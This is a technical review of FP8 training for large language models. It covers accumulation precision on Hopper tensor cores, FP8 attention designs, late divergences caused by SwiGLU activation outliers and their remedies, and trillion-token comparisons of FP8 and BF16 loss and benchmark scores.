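The 14-bit sums that DeepSeek found on Hopper GPUs come from the design of the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a tensor core takes 32 products at a time, shifts them to line up with the largest, and cuts off everything beyond 13 binary places. It then adds the result to a running total that also has 13 mantissa bits. Counting the leading 1, which floating-point formats don't store, this makes 14 bits, compared with 24 in FP32.

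A total with so few bits is prone to swamping. When the total is 1,024, for example, it can change only in steps of 0.125, compared with about 0.0001 in FP32, so adding a product of 0.1 has no effect. Cutting digits off (truncation) also always makes a number smaller in magnitude, whereas rounding to the nearest value errs in both directions. Truncation errors therefore add up when most of the products have the same sign.

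DeepSeek tested this by multiplying two random matrices, which required sums of 4,096 terms. The largest relative error was nearly 2%. Most entries would have had smaller errors, but some sums in training are much longer. For example, each entry of the weight gradient GᵀX adds up one product for every token that the GPU processes together.

DeepSeek's remedy resembles the chunked sums that Wang and colleagues used in 2018. After every 128 products, the software moves the partial sum to the general-purpose cores, divides out the scaling factors, and adds the result to a total in FP32. A sum of 4,096 products is thus split into 32 sums of 128. The transfers interrupt the multiplication, but one group of threads can keep multiplying while another moves its results. DeepSeek found that 128 products was the shortest interval that clearly improved accuracy without slowing training much.

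Other FP8 software for Hopper offers a similar choice. Its "fast accumulation" setting computes the whole sum in the tensor cores. Engineers turn it off for the backward pass because it is too inaccurate there.

The effect on the finished model is harder to determine. Zhao and colleagues credit the combination of precise sums and fine scaling with keeping DeepSeek's test models within 0.25% of BF16, but they don't say how much each contributed.

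It is also unclear whether newer GPUs need the remedy. Zhao and colleagues asked chip designers to make sums more precise, for example by using FP32, and to build scaling factors into the multiplication. They note that Blackwell has the built-in scaling but don't mention the precision of its sums. The 15-trillion-token run by Mishra and colleagues can't resolve this, because it only simulated MXFP8. In PyTorch's 70-billion-parameter runs on Blackwell chips, any inaccuracy in the sums did no visible harm, but those runs lasted only 2,500 steps.

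### Attention in FP8

Most recipes leave two of attention's matrix multiplications in 16 bits. Both come after linear layers have turned each token into three vectors, called the query, key and value. The first multiplication combines queries with keys to get a score for every pair of tokens. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the second multiplication uses these weights to average the values.

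Softmax is exponential, so it can magnify FP8 rounding errors when scores are large. If an error of 2% raises a score from 20 to 20.4, that token's weight relative to the others grows by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5. The same percentage error in a score of 1 changes the relative weight by only 2%.

*Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* tested four existing designs with both multiplications in FP8: Llama 3, Llama 3 with Fishman and colleagues' modified activation function, OLMo 2, and OP, a design meant to reduce outliers. All four diverged before 20 billion tokens, including OLMo 2 and OP, which already normalise their queries and keys.

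The FOG designs start from OP, which had removed two sources of outliers. The first is the gated activation function used in models such as Llama. It multiplies two projections of the same input, so its output can grow with the square of that input. The second is the normalisation step at the start of each sub-layer, which earlier research had linked to outliers. FOG uses ungated activation functions, with wider layers to keep the number of parameters the same. It also rescales the input to the first block so that activations start with a variance of 1.

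FOG's next change limits the attention scores. It divides each query and key by its root mean square, which fixes their lengths, so no score in the 1.5-billion-parameter model can exceed 16. OP does the same but multiplies the result by trainable factors, called gains, which removes the limit. In FP8, the gains grew explosively. Penalising large gains only delayed the divergence, so the FOG designs keep them constant. The fastest variant, FOG-flash, instead passes queries and keys through a tanh function, which keeps every entry between −1 and 1 and takes less computation.

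In a test with 390 million parameters, OP with constant gains trained normally until the learning rate began to fall at about 42 billion tokens, and then diverged. Outliers had built up in the later layers, where the outputs of all earlier layers accumulate. FOG therefore also normalises the output of each sub-layer before adding it to the earlier outputs, much as µnit Scaling does. With this last change, the run finished.

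The researchers then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 125 billion tokens and tested them on nine tasks. The average scores have a margin of error of 0.3 points:

| Design | BF16 | FP8, including attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 46.1 | diverged |
| FOG-max | 46.0 | 47.1 |
| FOG-opt | 45.7 | 46.0 |
| FOG-flash | 45.7 | 44.9 |

FOG-max and FOG-opt match the BF16 Llama model, but FOG-flash scores 1.2 points lower. Most of its deficit comes from two versions of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. On one of them, FOG-flash scores 33.8 in FP8 and 35.9 in BF16, while Llama scores 38.9, so the design explains more of that gap than FP8 does.

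FP8 is unlikely to have improved FOG-max by 1.1 points, because each score comes from a single training run and the margin of error doesn't include chance differences between runs. At 390 million parameters, all three designs scored 0.2 to 0.5 points lower in FP8 than in BF16. The scores rule out a large loss of quality but not a small one.

Standard transformers may still be able to use FP8 attention, despite the failures of the older designs. Every run used delayed scaling with one factor per matrix, the method most vulnerable to sudden outliers, and finer scaling might have prevented some of the divergences. The software could also have contributed. Tang and colleagues, who described the mismatch between forward and backward passes in 2026, found that it made models with FP8 attention fail, and they removed the mismatch without redesigning the model.

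So far, FP8 attention has saved little time. At 8 billion parameters, the FOG models trained 35% to 40% faster than Llama in BF16, but Llama with the modified activation function was already 34% faster when only its linear layers used FP8. At 1.5 billion parameters, FP8 attention brought no advantage. These tests used passages of 4,096 tokens. The saving should be greater in longer texts, where attention takes up a larger share of the arithmetic.

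## Why do some runs fail after hundreds of billions of tokens?

An FP8 run can fail late because a few of the model's activations grow far larger than the rest during training, and a recipe that worked for the early values no longer works. In the best-documented case, a 7-billion-parameter model trained normally for about 200 billion tokens and then diverged. Its activation function produced these outliers, but outliers in other runs have had other causes.

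### A run that failed after 200 billion tokens

Fishman and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on 256 of Intel's Gaudi2 chips using a standard FP8 recipe, with E4M3 in the forward pass, E5M2 in the backward pass, high-precision master weights and delayed scaling. At first the loss looked like that of a BF16 run. Somewhere between 200 and 220 billion tokens it shot up, while the BF16 run continued normally. The FP8 runs of Peng and colleagues had stopped at 100 billion tokens, too early to show the problem.

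The team then compared the largest activation in each layer over 50 training steps. At the start of training, these maxima hardly changed from step to step. After 200 billion tokens, huge values appeared in some steps but not others.

To find the source of the divergence, the team kept only the output of the SwiGLU activation function in BF16 and left the other linear layers in FP8. This run did not diverge, which is strong evidence that converting the SwiGLU output to FP8 caused the divergence, not attention or normalisation.

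### How SwiGLU produces outliers

After attention, each transformer block passes every token through a feed-forward network. In Llama models, this network multiplies the token's vector x by two weight matrices. One row from each matrix, w₁ and w₂, makes up a channel, and SwiGLU combines the two results into one number:

SwiGLU(x) = a × b × σ(b), where a = w₁·x and b = w₂·x

The function σ(b) = 1/(1 + e^(−b)) is a smooth gate, close to 0 when b is very negative and close to 1 when b is large. A final linear layer then combines all the channels. An outlier arises as follows:

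1. When b is large and positive, the gate is open and the output is roughly a × b.
2. If w₁ and w₂ point in unrelated directions, an input that makes b large usually leaves a small. With b = 40 and a = 1, the output is 40.
3. If the two vectors are the same, a equals b and the output is b². With b = 40, it is now 1,600.
4. Doubling the input then doubles both a and b, so the output is four times as large. Doubling the length of both weight vectors has the same effect.

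Older activation functions such as GELU, used in GPT-2 and GPT-3, work on one projection and grow only in proportion to it.

Delayed scaling works poorly here. Suppose the largest output in recent steps was 400, from a = b = 20, and the scaling factor maps 400 to the top of the format's range. A new token with a = b = 40 produces 1,600, which the conversion clips to 400, removing three quarters of its value. With GELU, the output would be 40 against a recent maximum of 20, so clipping would remove only half.

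### Why the weights align, and why it takes so long

Fishman and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. When training has settled, the pull of weight decay towards zero exactly balances the push from the data. If the gate is fully open or fully closed for nearly every token, σ(b) is effectively constant and w₁ and w₂ play interchangeable roles. The balance then becomes

w₁ = A w₂ and w₂ = A w₁

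where A is a symmetric matrix that depends on the data and the loss. The team concludes that w₁ and w₂ must be either identical or exactly opposite. Both cases produce large outputs, because an opposite pair only changes the sign.

The last step of this proof has a gap, because the two equations force the vectors to have the same length but not to align. For example, if A keeps the first coordinate and flips the sign of the second, w₁ = (1, 1) and w₂ = (1, −1) satisfy both equations but are perpendicular. The theory therefore explains how the vectors can align without proving that they must.

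The measurements are more convincing. In a channel that produced outliers, w₁ and w₂ were almost uncorrelated after 8 billion tokens. Their correlation rose steeply between 125 and 210 billion tokens, as both vectors grew longer, and the FP8 loss began to rise at about the same point. Other channels developed a strong negative correlation, which the theory also allows.

The theory accounts for the delay because it applies only under two conditions. The weights must have settled, which takes a long time, and the gate must be almost constant, which happens only after w₂ has grown large enough to push b far from zero for most tokens. Once w₂ passed that point, alignment was fast.

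A test with GELU fits this account. The team trained a GPT-3 model with 125 million parameters in FP8 for 300 billion tokens and saw no instability. But this model was far smaller than the one that failed, so the activation function may not be the only reason it stayed stable.

### Smooth-SwiGLU

Keeping the SwiGLU output in BF16 prevents the failure but gives up some speed, because the final linear layer of each feed-forward network then can't run in FP8. Fishman and colleagues therefore designed Smooth-SwiGLU, which gives each channel its own scaling factor:

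output of channel i = Q(sᵢ × SwiGLUᵢ(x)) / sᵢ

Q stands for conversion to FP8, and the software chooses sᵢ to fit the largest current value in the channel. An outlier in one channel therefore doesn't affect the accuracy of the others. Apart from rounding, the scaling leaves the function unchanged. After training, developers can merge the factors into the weights before and after SwiGLU, so the scaling adds no overhead when the model runs.

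The team measured the speed of each version on eight Gaudi2 chips, with software they had not optimised:

| Version | Samples per second | Gain over BF16 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 12.65 | | converged |
| FP8, SwiGLU output in BF16 | 16.07 | 27% | converged |
| FP8 with Smooth-SwiGLU | 16.89 | 34% | converged |
| FP8 with ordinary SwiGLU | 17.34 | 37% | diverged |

Smooth-SwiGLU thus costs less than 3% of the speed of the version that diverged.

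The finished models, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, performed similarly. The Smooth-SwiGLU model in this table also stored both of Adam's moments in FP8:

| Test | BF16 | FP8, SwiGLU output in BF16 | FP8 with Smooth-SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 61.98 | 61.73 | 62.10 |
| HellaSwag, accuracy | 68.30 | 68.03 | 68.37 |
| WinoGrande, accuracy | 64.25 | 64.40 | 65.43 |
| ARC-Challenge, accuracy | 37.37 | 37.20 | 37.80 |
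| WikiText, perplexity | 5.59 | 5.56 | 5.55 |
| LAMBADA, perplexity | 5.75 | 5.89 | 5.90 |

The Smooth-SwiGLU model has the highest accuracy on all four tests, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Both FP8 models are worse on LAMBADA perplexity, by 0.024 and 0.026 nats, and slightly better on WikiText. These results rule out serious damage, but they can't rule out a gap of a few thousandths of a nat, because the team ran each version only once and published the training losses only as curves.

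### The Apertus trial

A second late failure is harder to explain. *Apertus* (2025) describes two open Swiss language models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developers trained the smaller model in BF16 for about 8 trillion tokens, then switched to FP8 to save time. Throughput rose by about 26%, but the loss immediately rose by about 0.01 nats. After 300 billion tokens in FP8, the loss rose much further. The developers went back to an earlier checkpoint and finished the run in BF16 without trouble.

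The immediate rise in loss is not alarming. The weights were the same just before and after the switch, so at that moment FP8 could affect the loss only through rounding in the forward pass. Unlike Qiao's FP8-trained models, this model had not yet had a chance to adapt to that rounding.

The later rise is more serious, but the trial was not a controlled comparison, because the developers switched to FP8 in the middle of a run without a parallel BF16 run on the same batches. They also doubled the batch size at about the same point, which can change the loss. They had already trained the model on 8 trillion tokens, so the trial doesn't show how long an FP8 run from scratch would have lasted.

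Still, the explanation for the Llama 2 failure doesn't fit this one. Apertus doesn't use SwiGLU, so it has no pair of weight vectors to align. Its activation function, xIELU, takes a single projection z. For positive values it is

xIELU(z) = αz² + 0.5z

where α is a trainable number. The FP8 trial also used current scaling, which doesn't clip sudden outliers. An outlier could still have spoiled the small values that shared its factor, but the developers did not establish the cause.

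### Squaring alone does not explain the failures

The FOG-max model in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* also uses xIELU, and it trained smoothly in FP8 for 420 billion tokens, about twice as long as the Llama 2 model lasted. It did so even with delayed scaling and attention in FP8. The paper concludes that the quadratic growth of SwiGLU can't be the whole explanation.

| Run | Activation function | Scaling factors from | Normalisation | Tokens in FP8 | Outcome |
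|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | SwiGLU | earlier steps | start of each sub-layer | about 200 billion | diverged |
| Apertus, 8 billion | xIELU | current values | start of each sub-layer | about 300 billion, after 8 trillion in BF16 | loss rose sharply |
| FOG-max, 1.5 billion | xIELU | earlier steps | end of each sub-layer | 420 billion | stable |

A squaring function turns large inputs into very large outputs, but it does little harm if its inputs stay small, which the FOG design tries to ensure. Apertus and FOG-max use the same activation function but put normalisation in different places, and earlier research had linked outliers to normalisation at the start of a sub-layer. This difference may explain why Apertus failed and FOG-max didn't, although the two also differ in size and in how long they had trained.

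However, FOG-max doesn't disprove the account of the Llama 2 failure. FOG-max uses xIELU, which squares its input from the first step, so the scaling factors always reflect the squaring. SwiGLU becomes a problem when its weights align, which changes the size of its outputs after a long stable period. The experiment that kept the SwiGLU output in BF16 is still good evidence that this late change caused the Llama 2 failure.

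The 420-billion-token run is also a limited test of stability, because it never lowered its learning rate and a related design had failed at exactly that stage. A shorter FOG-max run, of 125 billion tokens, did get through that stage. The BF16 Llama run plotted beside the 420-billion-token run ended earlier, so their quality can't be compared at the end. The researchers consider 420 billion tokens a demanding test for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, because smaller models diverged earlier than larger ones with attention in FP8. But the smaller models also had higher learning rates, which could explain the difference.

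### Kurtosis as an early warning

The loss is a poor warning sign, because it can look normal until shortly before a run fails. The FOG researchers instead track kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. For the activations x of one token, it is

kurtosis = mean(x⁴) / (mean(x²))²

The paper's printed formula has the variance of x² in the denominator. This must be a mistake, because that ratio would fall as outliers grew.

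If all the activations have the same magnitude, the kurtosis is 1. For a normal distribution, it is about 3. If 2,047 activations have a magnitude of 1 and one has a magnitude of 100, the kurtosis is about 1,400. The researchers average the kurtosis over all tokens, and usually over all layers.

They show one failed run with FP8 attention in detail:

| Signal | First clear sign of trouble |
|---|---|
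| Kurtosis of the queries, keys and values | about 3 billion tokens |
| Size of the gradients | about 12 billion tokens |
| Loss | about 15 billion tokens |

In healthy runs, this kurtosis grew more and more slowly. In the failed run, it stopped following that pattern a fifth of the way to the point where the loss diverged. A developer tracking kurtosis could have stopped the run, or switched attention back to BF16, long before the loss showed a problem.

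It is unclear how reliable this warning is. The example is a single run, examined after it had failed, and the paper gives no threshold above which a developer should act. A warning at 3 billion tokens for a failure at 15 billion also doesn't show that kurtosis would predict a failure at 200 billion. In the Llama 2 model, the weights were still nearly uncorrelated early in training, so there may have been little to detect.

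Kurtosis also doesn't measure overall size. If every activation of one token became a thousand times larger, that token's kurtosis would stay the same, but the token could make a scaling factor it shared with other tokens unsuitable for them. It therefore makes sense to also track the largest value in each matrix, which delayed scaling already records.

### Preventing the outliers

Smooth-SwiGLU makes outliers easier to store but leaves them in the model. Other methods try to stop them from forming. Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, add a penalty for large activations to the training loss:

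penalty = 0.01 × mean((|x| / 3)⁴)

Here x stands for the outputs of the transformer blocks. An output of 3 adds 1 to the sum being averaged, while an output of 30 adds 10,000, so the penalty strongly limits extreme values and hardly affects ordinary ones.

Liang and colleagues argue that weights can produce outliers even without a gate. In an ordinary feed-forward network, the first matrix amplifies some directions more than others. If a row of the second matrix lines up with a strongly amplified direction, and a token's vector does too, the output is very large. They checked this on an image model by multiplying the amplification by the two degrees of alignment, and got 938, close to the actual outlier of 880. Something similar could have happened in Apertus, but nobody seems to have tested it.

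Their FP8 experiments are less convincing. GPT-2-type models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters all collapsed in ordinary FP8, ending at perplexities of 67 to 179, but the set-up was deliberately harsh. It took scaling factors from only the last 16 steps and used FP8 for normalisation and the output layer, which most recipes avoid. At 350 and 774 million parameters, even the BF16 baselines collapsed at some point. Micikevicius and colleagues trained similar GPT-3 models in simulated FP8 without such collapses.

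With the penalty, all the FP8 runs finished, and no activation exceeded about 20. Their perplexity was even better than that of the BF16 models without the penalty. The fairer comparison is with BF16 models that also had the penalty, which Liang and colleagues report for four sizes:

| Parameters | BF16 with penalty | FP8 with penalty | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 18.68 | 19.26 | 0.031 |
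| 350 million | 15.18 | 15.64 | 0.030 |
| 774 million | 13.79 | 13.89 | 0.007 |
| 1.6 billion | 12.39 | 12.58 | 0.015 |

The penalty made FP8 training stable here, but FP8 still did worse than BF16 every time, mostly by several times the 0.005 nats found in the best short comparisons. The harsh set-up probably accounts for much of the difference.

A much longer run suggests that the penalty also works in practice. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model with 7.4 billion parameters that resembles the failed Llama 2 model in the relevant ways. It uses SwiGLU, normalises at the start of each sub-layer, and takes one scaling factor per matrix from a history of 1,024 steps. With the penalty, it trained in FP8 on about 4.2 trillion tokens, some 20 times as many as the Llama 2 model did before failing. The developers call suppressing outliers crucial, but they also used a different optimizer, Muon, and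 a different attention design, so the penalty may not fully explain the result.

A simpler method is to limit the activation function itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) traces loss spikes to outliers in the expert layers. It restricts a to between −10 and 10 and caps the gated part at 10, so no output can exceed 100. It keeps these limits while training two models, on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, but it also changes how the models route tokens to experts whenever a spike occurs, so the effect of the limits alone is unknown.

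Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, object that a hard limit discards information. Their function grows quickly for small inputs and almost linearly for large ones. For positive b it is

PowLU = a × b^(3/(√b + 1)) × σ(b)

When both projections are equal, the functions compare as follows:

| a and b | GELU (one projection) | SwiGLU | SwiGLU limited as in DeepSeek-V4 | PowLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
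| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| 30 | 30 | 900 | 100 | 145 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 351 |

Jiang and colleagues, at Ant Group, compared the activation functions while training a large mixture-of-experts model. With ordinary SwiGLU, the BF16 run stayed stable, but the FP8 run had loss spikes after about 76,200 steps. A version of SwiGLU with hard limits also had a loss spike in FP8, at about step 77,000. With PowLU, the loss stayed smooth throughout the period they plotted.

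The two SwiGLU runs again show that outliers which BF16 can handle may destabilise FP8. The evidence for PowLU is weaker. The team trained the model with SwiGLU first and swapped in the other functions partway through. The swap raised the loss for a while, which makes the final losses hard to compare. The hard limits also seemed to work for several hundred steps before they failed, so a smooth loss curve soon after the swap doesn't show that PowLU would stay stable for another trillion tokens.

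## Do they still match after a trillion tokens or more?

FP8 and BF16 models still very nearly match. In the long comparisons that give figures, the FP8 loss stayed within about 0.25% of the BF16 loss, and often within 0.1%, which is no worse than in the short runs. Benchmark scores also show no consistent difference. However, these results come from single runs in each format, mostly by companies that sell FP8 chips or chose FP8 for their own models.

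### Mixture-of-experts models

DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter model only once, so it did not compare formats at that size. Zhao and colleagues explain that testing every technique at full size would have been too expensive, so the company tested each one on smaller models before combining them all in the full run. To test FP8, it trained two matched pairs of mixture-of-experts models, one pair with about 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and the other with about 230 billion on roughly 0.9 trillion. Both tests used block scaling and the more precise sums. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the relative difference in loss stayed below 0.25% in both.

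At a loss of 2, DeepSeek's limit of 0.25% is 0.005 nats, about the size of the gap in the best short comparisons. The actual differences may have been much smaller, but DeepSeek published only smoothed loss curves, without final figures or benchmark scores for the pairs. It describes 0.25% as "well within the acceptable range of training randomness". Losses in the repeated trillion-token runs by Agrusa and colleagues differed by at most 0.06%, which suggests a narrower range. A gap close to DeepSeek's limit would therefore probably be real, though small.

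Ant Group later tested a similar recipe on a larger model. The technical report *Every Activation Boosted* compares Ling-1T, which uses about 50 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, with a BF16 baseline over 900 billion tokens. The losses differed by about 0.1% on average and by no more than 0.25%, and benchmark scores showed no significant difference. The model's download page, inclusionAI's *Ling-1T*, gives 0.1% as the maximum difference in loss over a trillion tokens. The report's figures are safer to use because they are more detailed and more cautious.

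Both companies' tests covered only the early part of a full training run. DeepSeek trained its larger pair of models on 6% as many tokens as the final DeepSeek-V3, and the Ling-1T comparison covered less than 5% of that model's training. Ling-1T's developers merge saved checkpoints, which has a similar effect to lowering the learning rate at the end of training in the usual way. Their comparison would therefore miss a gap that opens only while the learning rate is falling.

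Mishra and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model on a trillion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end. The model had 16 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token. The final loss in MXFP8 was within 0.1% of the BF16 loss.

### Dense models on up to 15 trillion tokens

The matched pairs trained on the most tokens are dense models with 8 billion parameters. While preparing to train its 56-billion-parameter model in FP8, NVIDIA ran a series of smaller comparisons, each on at least a trillion tokens. *Nemotron-H* reports the loss gap for a pair trained on 3 trillion tokens and benchmark scores for a pair trained on 15 trillion. The FP8 runs used one scaling factor per matrix, computed from the matrix's current values, and E5M2 for gradients.

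The FP8 loss was almost always higher than the BF16 loss, typically by less than 0.1% on both training and validation text. Chance could explain one difference of that size, but it is less likely to explain why FP8 had the higher loss in nearly every experiment. FP8 probably made these models slightly worse at predicting text.

At a loss of 2, a 0.1% gap is 0.002 nats. Under the scaling laws used earlier, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9% to 19% more text to close that gap. FP8 is often fast enough to process more than that much extra text in the time BF16 training would take. NVIDIA gave its FP8 models no extra text, because they already did as well as the BF16 models on benchmarks.

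The MXFP8 run by Mishra and colleagues was equally long, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The model's validation perplexity stayed within 0.5% of the BF16 model's throughout, a loss gap of at most 0.005 nats. It also matched the BF16 and per-tensor FP8 models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and on the average of nine reasoning tests.

This run lasted about 2.4 million steps, and the learning rate fell to 1% of its peak, so the comparison covers a complete training schedule. It is the best evidence that MXFP8 can support a full-length run, although the FP8 was simulated.

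At this length, making up even 0.005 nats would take a lot of extra training text. The final gap may have been much smaller, but Mishra and colleagues published only the limit and the curves.

The two 15-trillion-token comparisons may also not be independent, because the BF16 and per-tensor FP8 runs could be the same in both papers. Both comparisons come from NVIDIA, use 8-billion-parameter transformers and change the training data after 60% of the run.

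### Why the gap may widen at the end

In Nemotron-H's 3-trillion-token pair, the gap was large at first, shrank, and then grew again in the last stage. The gap also tended to widen in the last quarter of training in NVIDIA's other trials. NVIDIA conjectures that very small gradients dominate this period and that many of them round to zero, even in E5M2.

With one scaling factor per matrix, E5M2 rounds an entry to zero only if it is smaller than about one 7.5-billionth of the largest entry. Losing such an entry hardly matters if it is added to much larger ones, but each weight's gradient is a separate sum, and some sums may contain only tiny entries. Adam divides a gradient by its usual size, so a weight with tiny gradients can still change about as fast as any other. If all its gradients become zero, the data no longer changes it. The conjecture is therefore plausible, but NVIDIA does not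 report how many gradients its runs lost.

The falling learning rate could also widen the gap even if no gradients become zero. While the optimizer takes large steps, the weights move so much that a small rounding error makes little difference. As the steps get smaller, a BF16 model can settle more precisely, but FP8 rounding remains as coarse as before. Agrusa and colleagues saw the gap widen during this stage in their 4-bit runs.

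The training data may matter too. NVIDIA changed the data mixture for its final Nemotron-H models after 60% and 80% of training. If the 3-trillion-token pair followed the same plan, the second change came close to the point where the gap began to grow. Text that is easier to predict lowers the loss, so the same gap in nats is a larger percentage of it.

A direct test would be to resume the FP8 run from a checkpoint three quarters of the way through, using BF16 gradients but keeping weights and activations in FP8. If the gap stopped growing, the FP8 gradients would be the cause, although the test would not show whether the problem was gradient values being rounded to zero or ordinary rounding error.

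The closest measurements come from Ling-mini-2.0, a smaller model in the same family as Ling-1T. Ant Group tracked underflow (the share of values that become zero in FP8) and distortion (how closely the converted matrix resembles the original). With block scaling, few activations or gradients became zero. *Native FP8 Mixed Precision Training for Ling 2.0, Open Sourced!* (2025) reports that the loss gap settled at about 0.1% and showed no sign of rising, though it doesn't give the number of tokens.

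This fits NVIDIA's conjecture, since finer scaling should preserve small gradients. But if Ling-mini-2.0 was also trained at a constant learning rate, that could explain the steady gap just as well.

The monitoring did find larger errors in the last layers, in the regrouped copy of the gradients that the software uses to compute weight gradients. Ant Group considers these errors harmless because an error in a weight gradient doesn't pass to other layers. But they might still build up over many steps, as happened with the attention fault that Tang and colleagues describe. The steady loss gap is better evidence that they were harmless.

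### Benchmark scores after a trillion tokens

NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* gives the most detailed scores for long runs. Its introduction mentions runs of several hundred billion tokens, but its description of the experiments gives 1 trillion. NVIDIA trained Llama 3 8B on a public dataset, DCLM, and on an internal one. It also trained a similar 8-billion-parameter research model on the internal data. All the runs used B200 chips, so the FP8 arithmetic was done in hardware rather than simulated.

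The loss curves for BF16, per-tensor FP8 and MXFP8 largely overlapped. NVIDIA then tested every model in BF16, so the scores reflect only the effects of training:

| Model and data | Test | BF16 | Per-tensor FP8 | MXFP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DCLM | MMLU | 45.98 | 46.00 | 46.56 |
| | HellaSwag | 76.44 | 75.25 | 75.46 |
| | WinoGrande | 70.17 | 70.24 | 71.27 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 51.28 | 49.91 | 51.11 |
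| Llama 3 8B, internal data | MMLU | 52.73 | 52.46 | 53.70 |
| | HellaSwag | 75.71 | 75.65 | 75.54 |
| | WinoGrande | 67.88 | 70.17 | 69.69 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 51.37 | 54.52 | 51.62 |
| Research model, internal data | MMLU | 53.00 | 52.62 | 52.38 |
| | HellaSwag | 76.98 | 75.81 | 76.55 |
| | WinoGrande | 70.40 | 70.80 | 69.77 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 55.89 | 54.44 | 53.58 |

Averaged over all twelve comparisons, per-tensor FP8 scored within 0.01 points of BF16, and MXFP8 scored 0.05 points below it. Individual scores varied far more. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, per-tensor FP8 was 1.4 points worse than BF16 when Llama 3 trained on DCLM but 3.2 points better when it trained on the internal data. The test has 1,172 questions, so the standard error of such a difference is about 2 points if the two models' answers are independent.

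MXFP8 scored higher than per-tensor FP8 in only six of the twelve benchmark comparisons, so the scores don't support NVIDIA's conclusion that MXFP8 performs slightly better.

HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, is the only one of the four tests on which BF16 scored highest in all three set-ups. If the format made no difference, BF16 would lead the other two in all three set-ups on a given test about one time in 27. This is weak evidence, because any of the four tests could have shown the pattern by chance. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, far more than WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge, so a small loss of quality is more likely to show up in its scores. But MMLU has even more questions, and BF16 did not lead there in all three set-ups.

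Engineers at IBM and Meta also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, with one scaling factor per matrix. Hoang Trong, Karve and colleagues (2024), in *Supercharging Training using float8 and FSDP2*, report an average accuracy of 59% in FP8 and 60% in BF16 over eight tests. BF16 led by 5 points on WinoGrande and by 3 on MMLU, where both models were close to the 25% expected from guessing.

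This result can't settle the question, because the BF16 run used half the batch size. Hoang Trong and colleagues suggest that the smaller batches may have improved its scores, and they expect the differences to disappear with better settings. They may be right, but showing it would require repeating the comparison with equal batch sizes.

### Higher scores despite a higher loss

In the Nemotron-H experiments, the FP8 models had slightly higher losses than the BF16 models, but their benchmark scores were as good or better. In the pair trained on 15 trillion tokens, the FP8 model's scores stayed level with or ahead of the BF16 model's as training progressed. NVIDIA also says that per-tensor FP8 often did substantially better on coding and mathematics.

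Equal scores are unsurprising. If accuracy fell as loss rose at the same rate as in *Full-Stack FP4*, a gap of 0.002 nats would lower the average score by about 0.01 points, far too little to measure on these benchmarks. Almost anything else that affects the scores could therefore put FP8 ahead.

The substantially better scores in coding and mathematics need another explanation, and the simplest is noise. In the three repeats by Agrusa and colleagues, MMLU-Pro scores varied by nearly 3 points even though the losses were almost the same. Coding tests can be even noisier. HumanEval, which NVIDIA uses for its finished Nemotron-H models, has only 164 problems. If two models each solve about 60% of them and their answers are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is more than 5 points.

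A lead that lasts through much of a run is not much stronger evidence than a lead at a single checkpoint. Each checkpoint develops from the one before, so a model that gains a small advantage by chance can keep it for a long time. Similar leads in many separate pairs of models would be harder to attribute to chance. NVIDIA says that FP8 "often" did better, but doesn't say how many pairs it compared or give the scores for each.

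FP8 training could also have a real benefit, but it would have to be specific to skills such as coding. Rounding adds noise, and some kinds of noise stop a network from fitting its training data too closely, which should normally lower the loss on validation text. NVIDIA found that the FP8 models' validation loss was typically higher too, so prediction got slightly worse overall. Running the finished model in FP8 doesn't explain the higher scores either, because the FP8-trained models usually did slightly better when NVIDIA tested them in BF16.

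NVIDIA's explanation is that loss was an unreliable predictor of benchmark scores. The company often saw models with lower losses do worse on the tests. Loss and scores can disagree because the loss averages over every token, and most tokens have little to do with solving a problem. For example, one wrong digit in a calculation can spoil the answer while barely changing the average loss. But this doesn't explain why the disagreement should favour FP8.

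The other long comparisons give little evidence of a real benefit. Per-tensor FP8 showed no overall advantage in NVIDIA's three trillion-token set-ups, and Mishra and colleagues found that the formats performed equally well after 15 trillion tokens. Neither comparison included coding or mathematical problem-solving, so they don't directly test NVIDIA's strongest claim. For now, the higher scores are most likely noise, and the small loss gap is a better guide to FP8's effect.

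Repeating the runs with different seeds could show whether the difference between FP8 and BF16 is larger than chance variation. A range of 3 points among three runs suggests a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The difference between one FP8 run and one BF16 run would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Five runs in each format would reduce the standard error of the average difference to about 1.1 points, enough to confirm a gain of 3 points but not a gain of 1.

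If FP8 kept its lead in coding and mathematics across seeds, the benefit would be real, but if the lead changed sign, it was probably noise. The BF16 repeats would also show how well loss predicts scores when the format stays the same. If two BF16 runs differed in loss by 0.1% and the one with the higher loss often scored better on benchmarks, the pattern in Nemotron-H would need no special explanation. Ten runs of 15 trillion tokens would be very expensive, but a first test could use runs of a trillion tokens, the length of Agrusa and colleagues' repeats.

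### Who ran the tests

NVIDIA, which sells the chips, produced about half of the long comparisons. Fishman and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter pair on Intel chips, and DeepSeek and Ant Group were testing recipes for their own models. These companies have reasons to present FP8 favourably, but DeepSeek and Ant Group also had a strong reason to find problems early, because a poor recipe could have spoiled a far more expensive run.

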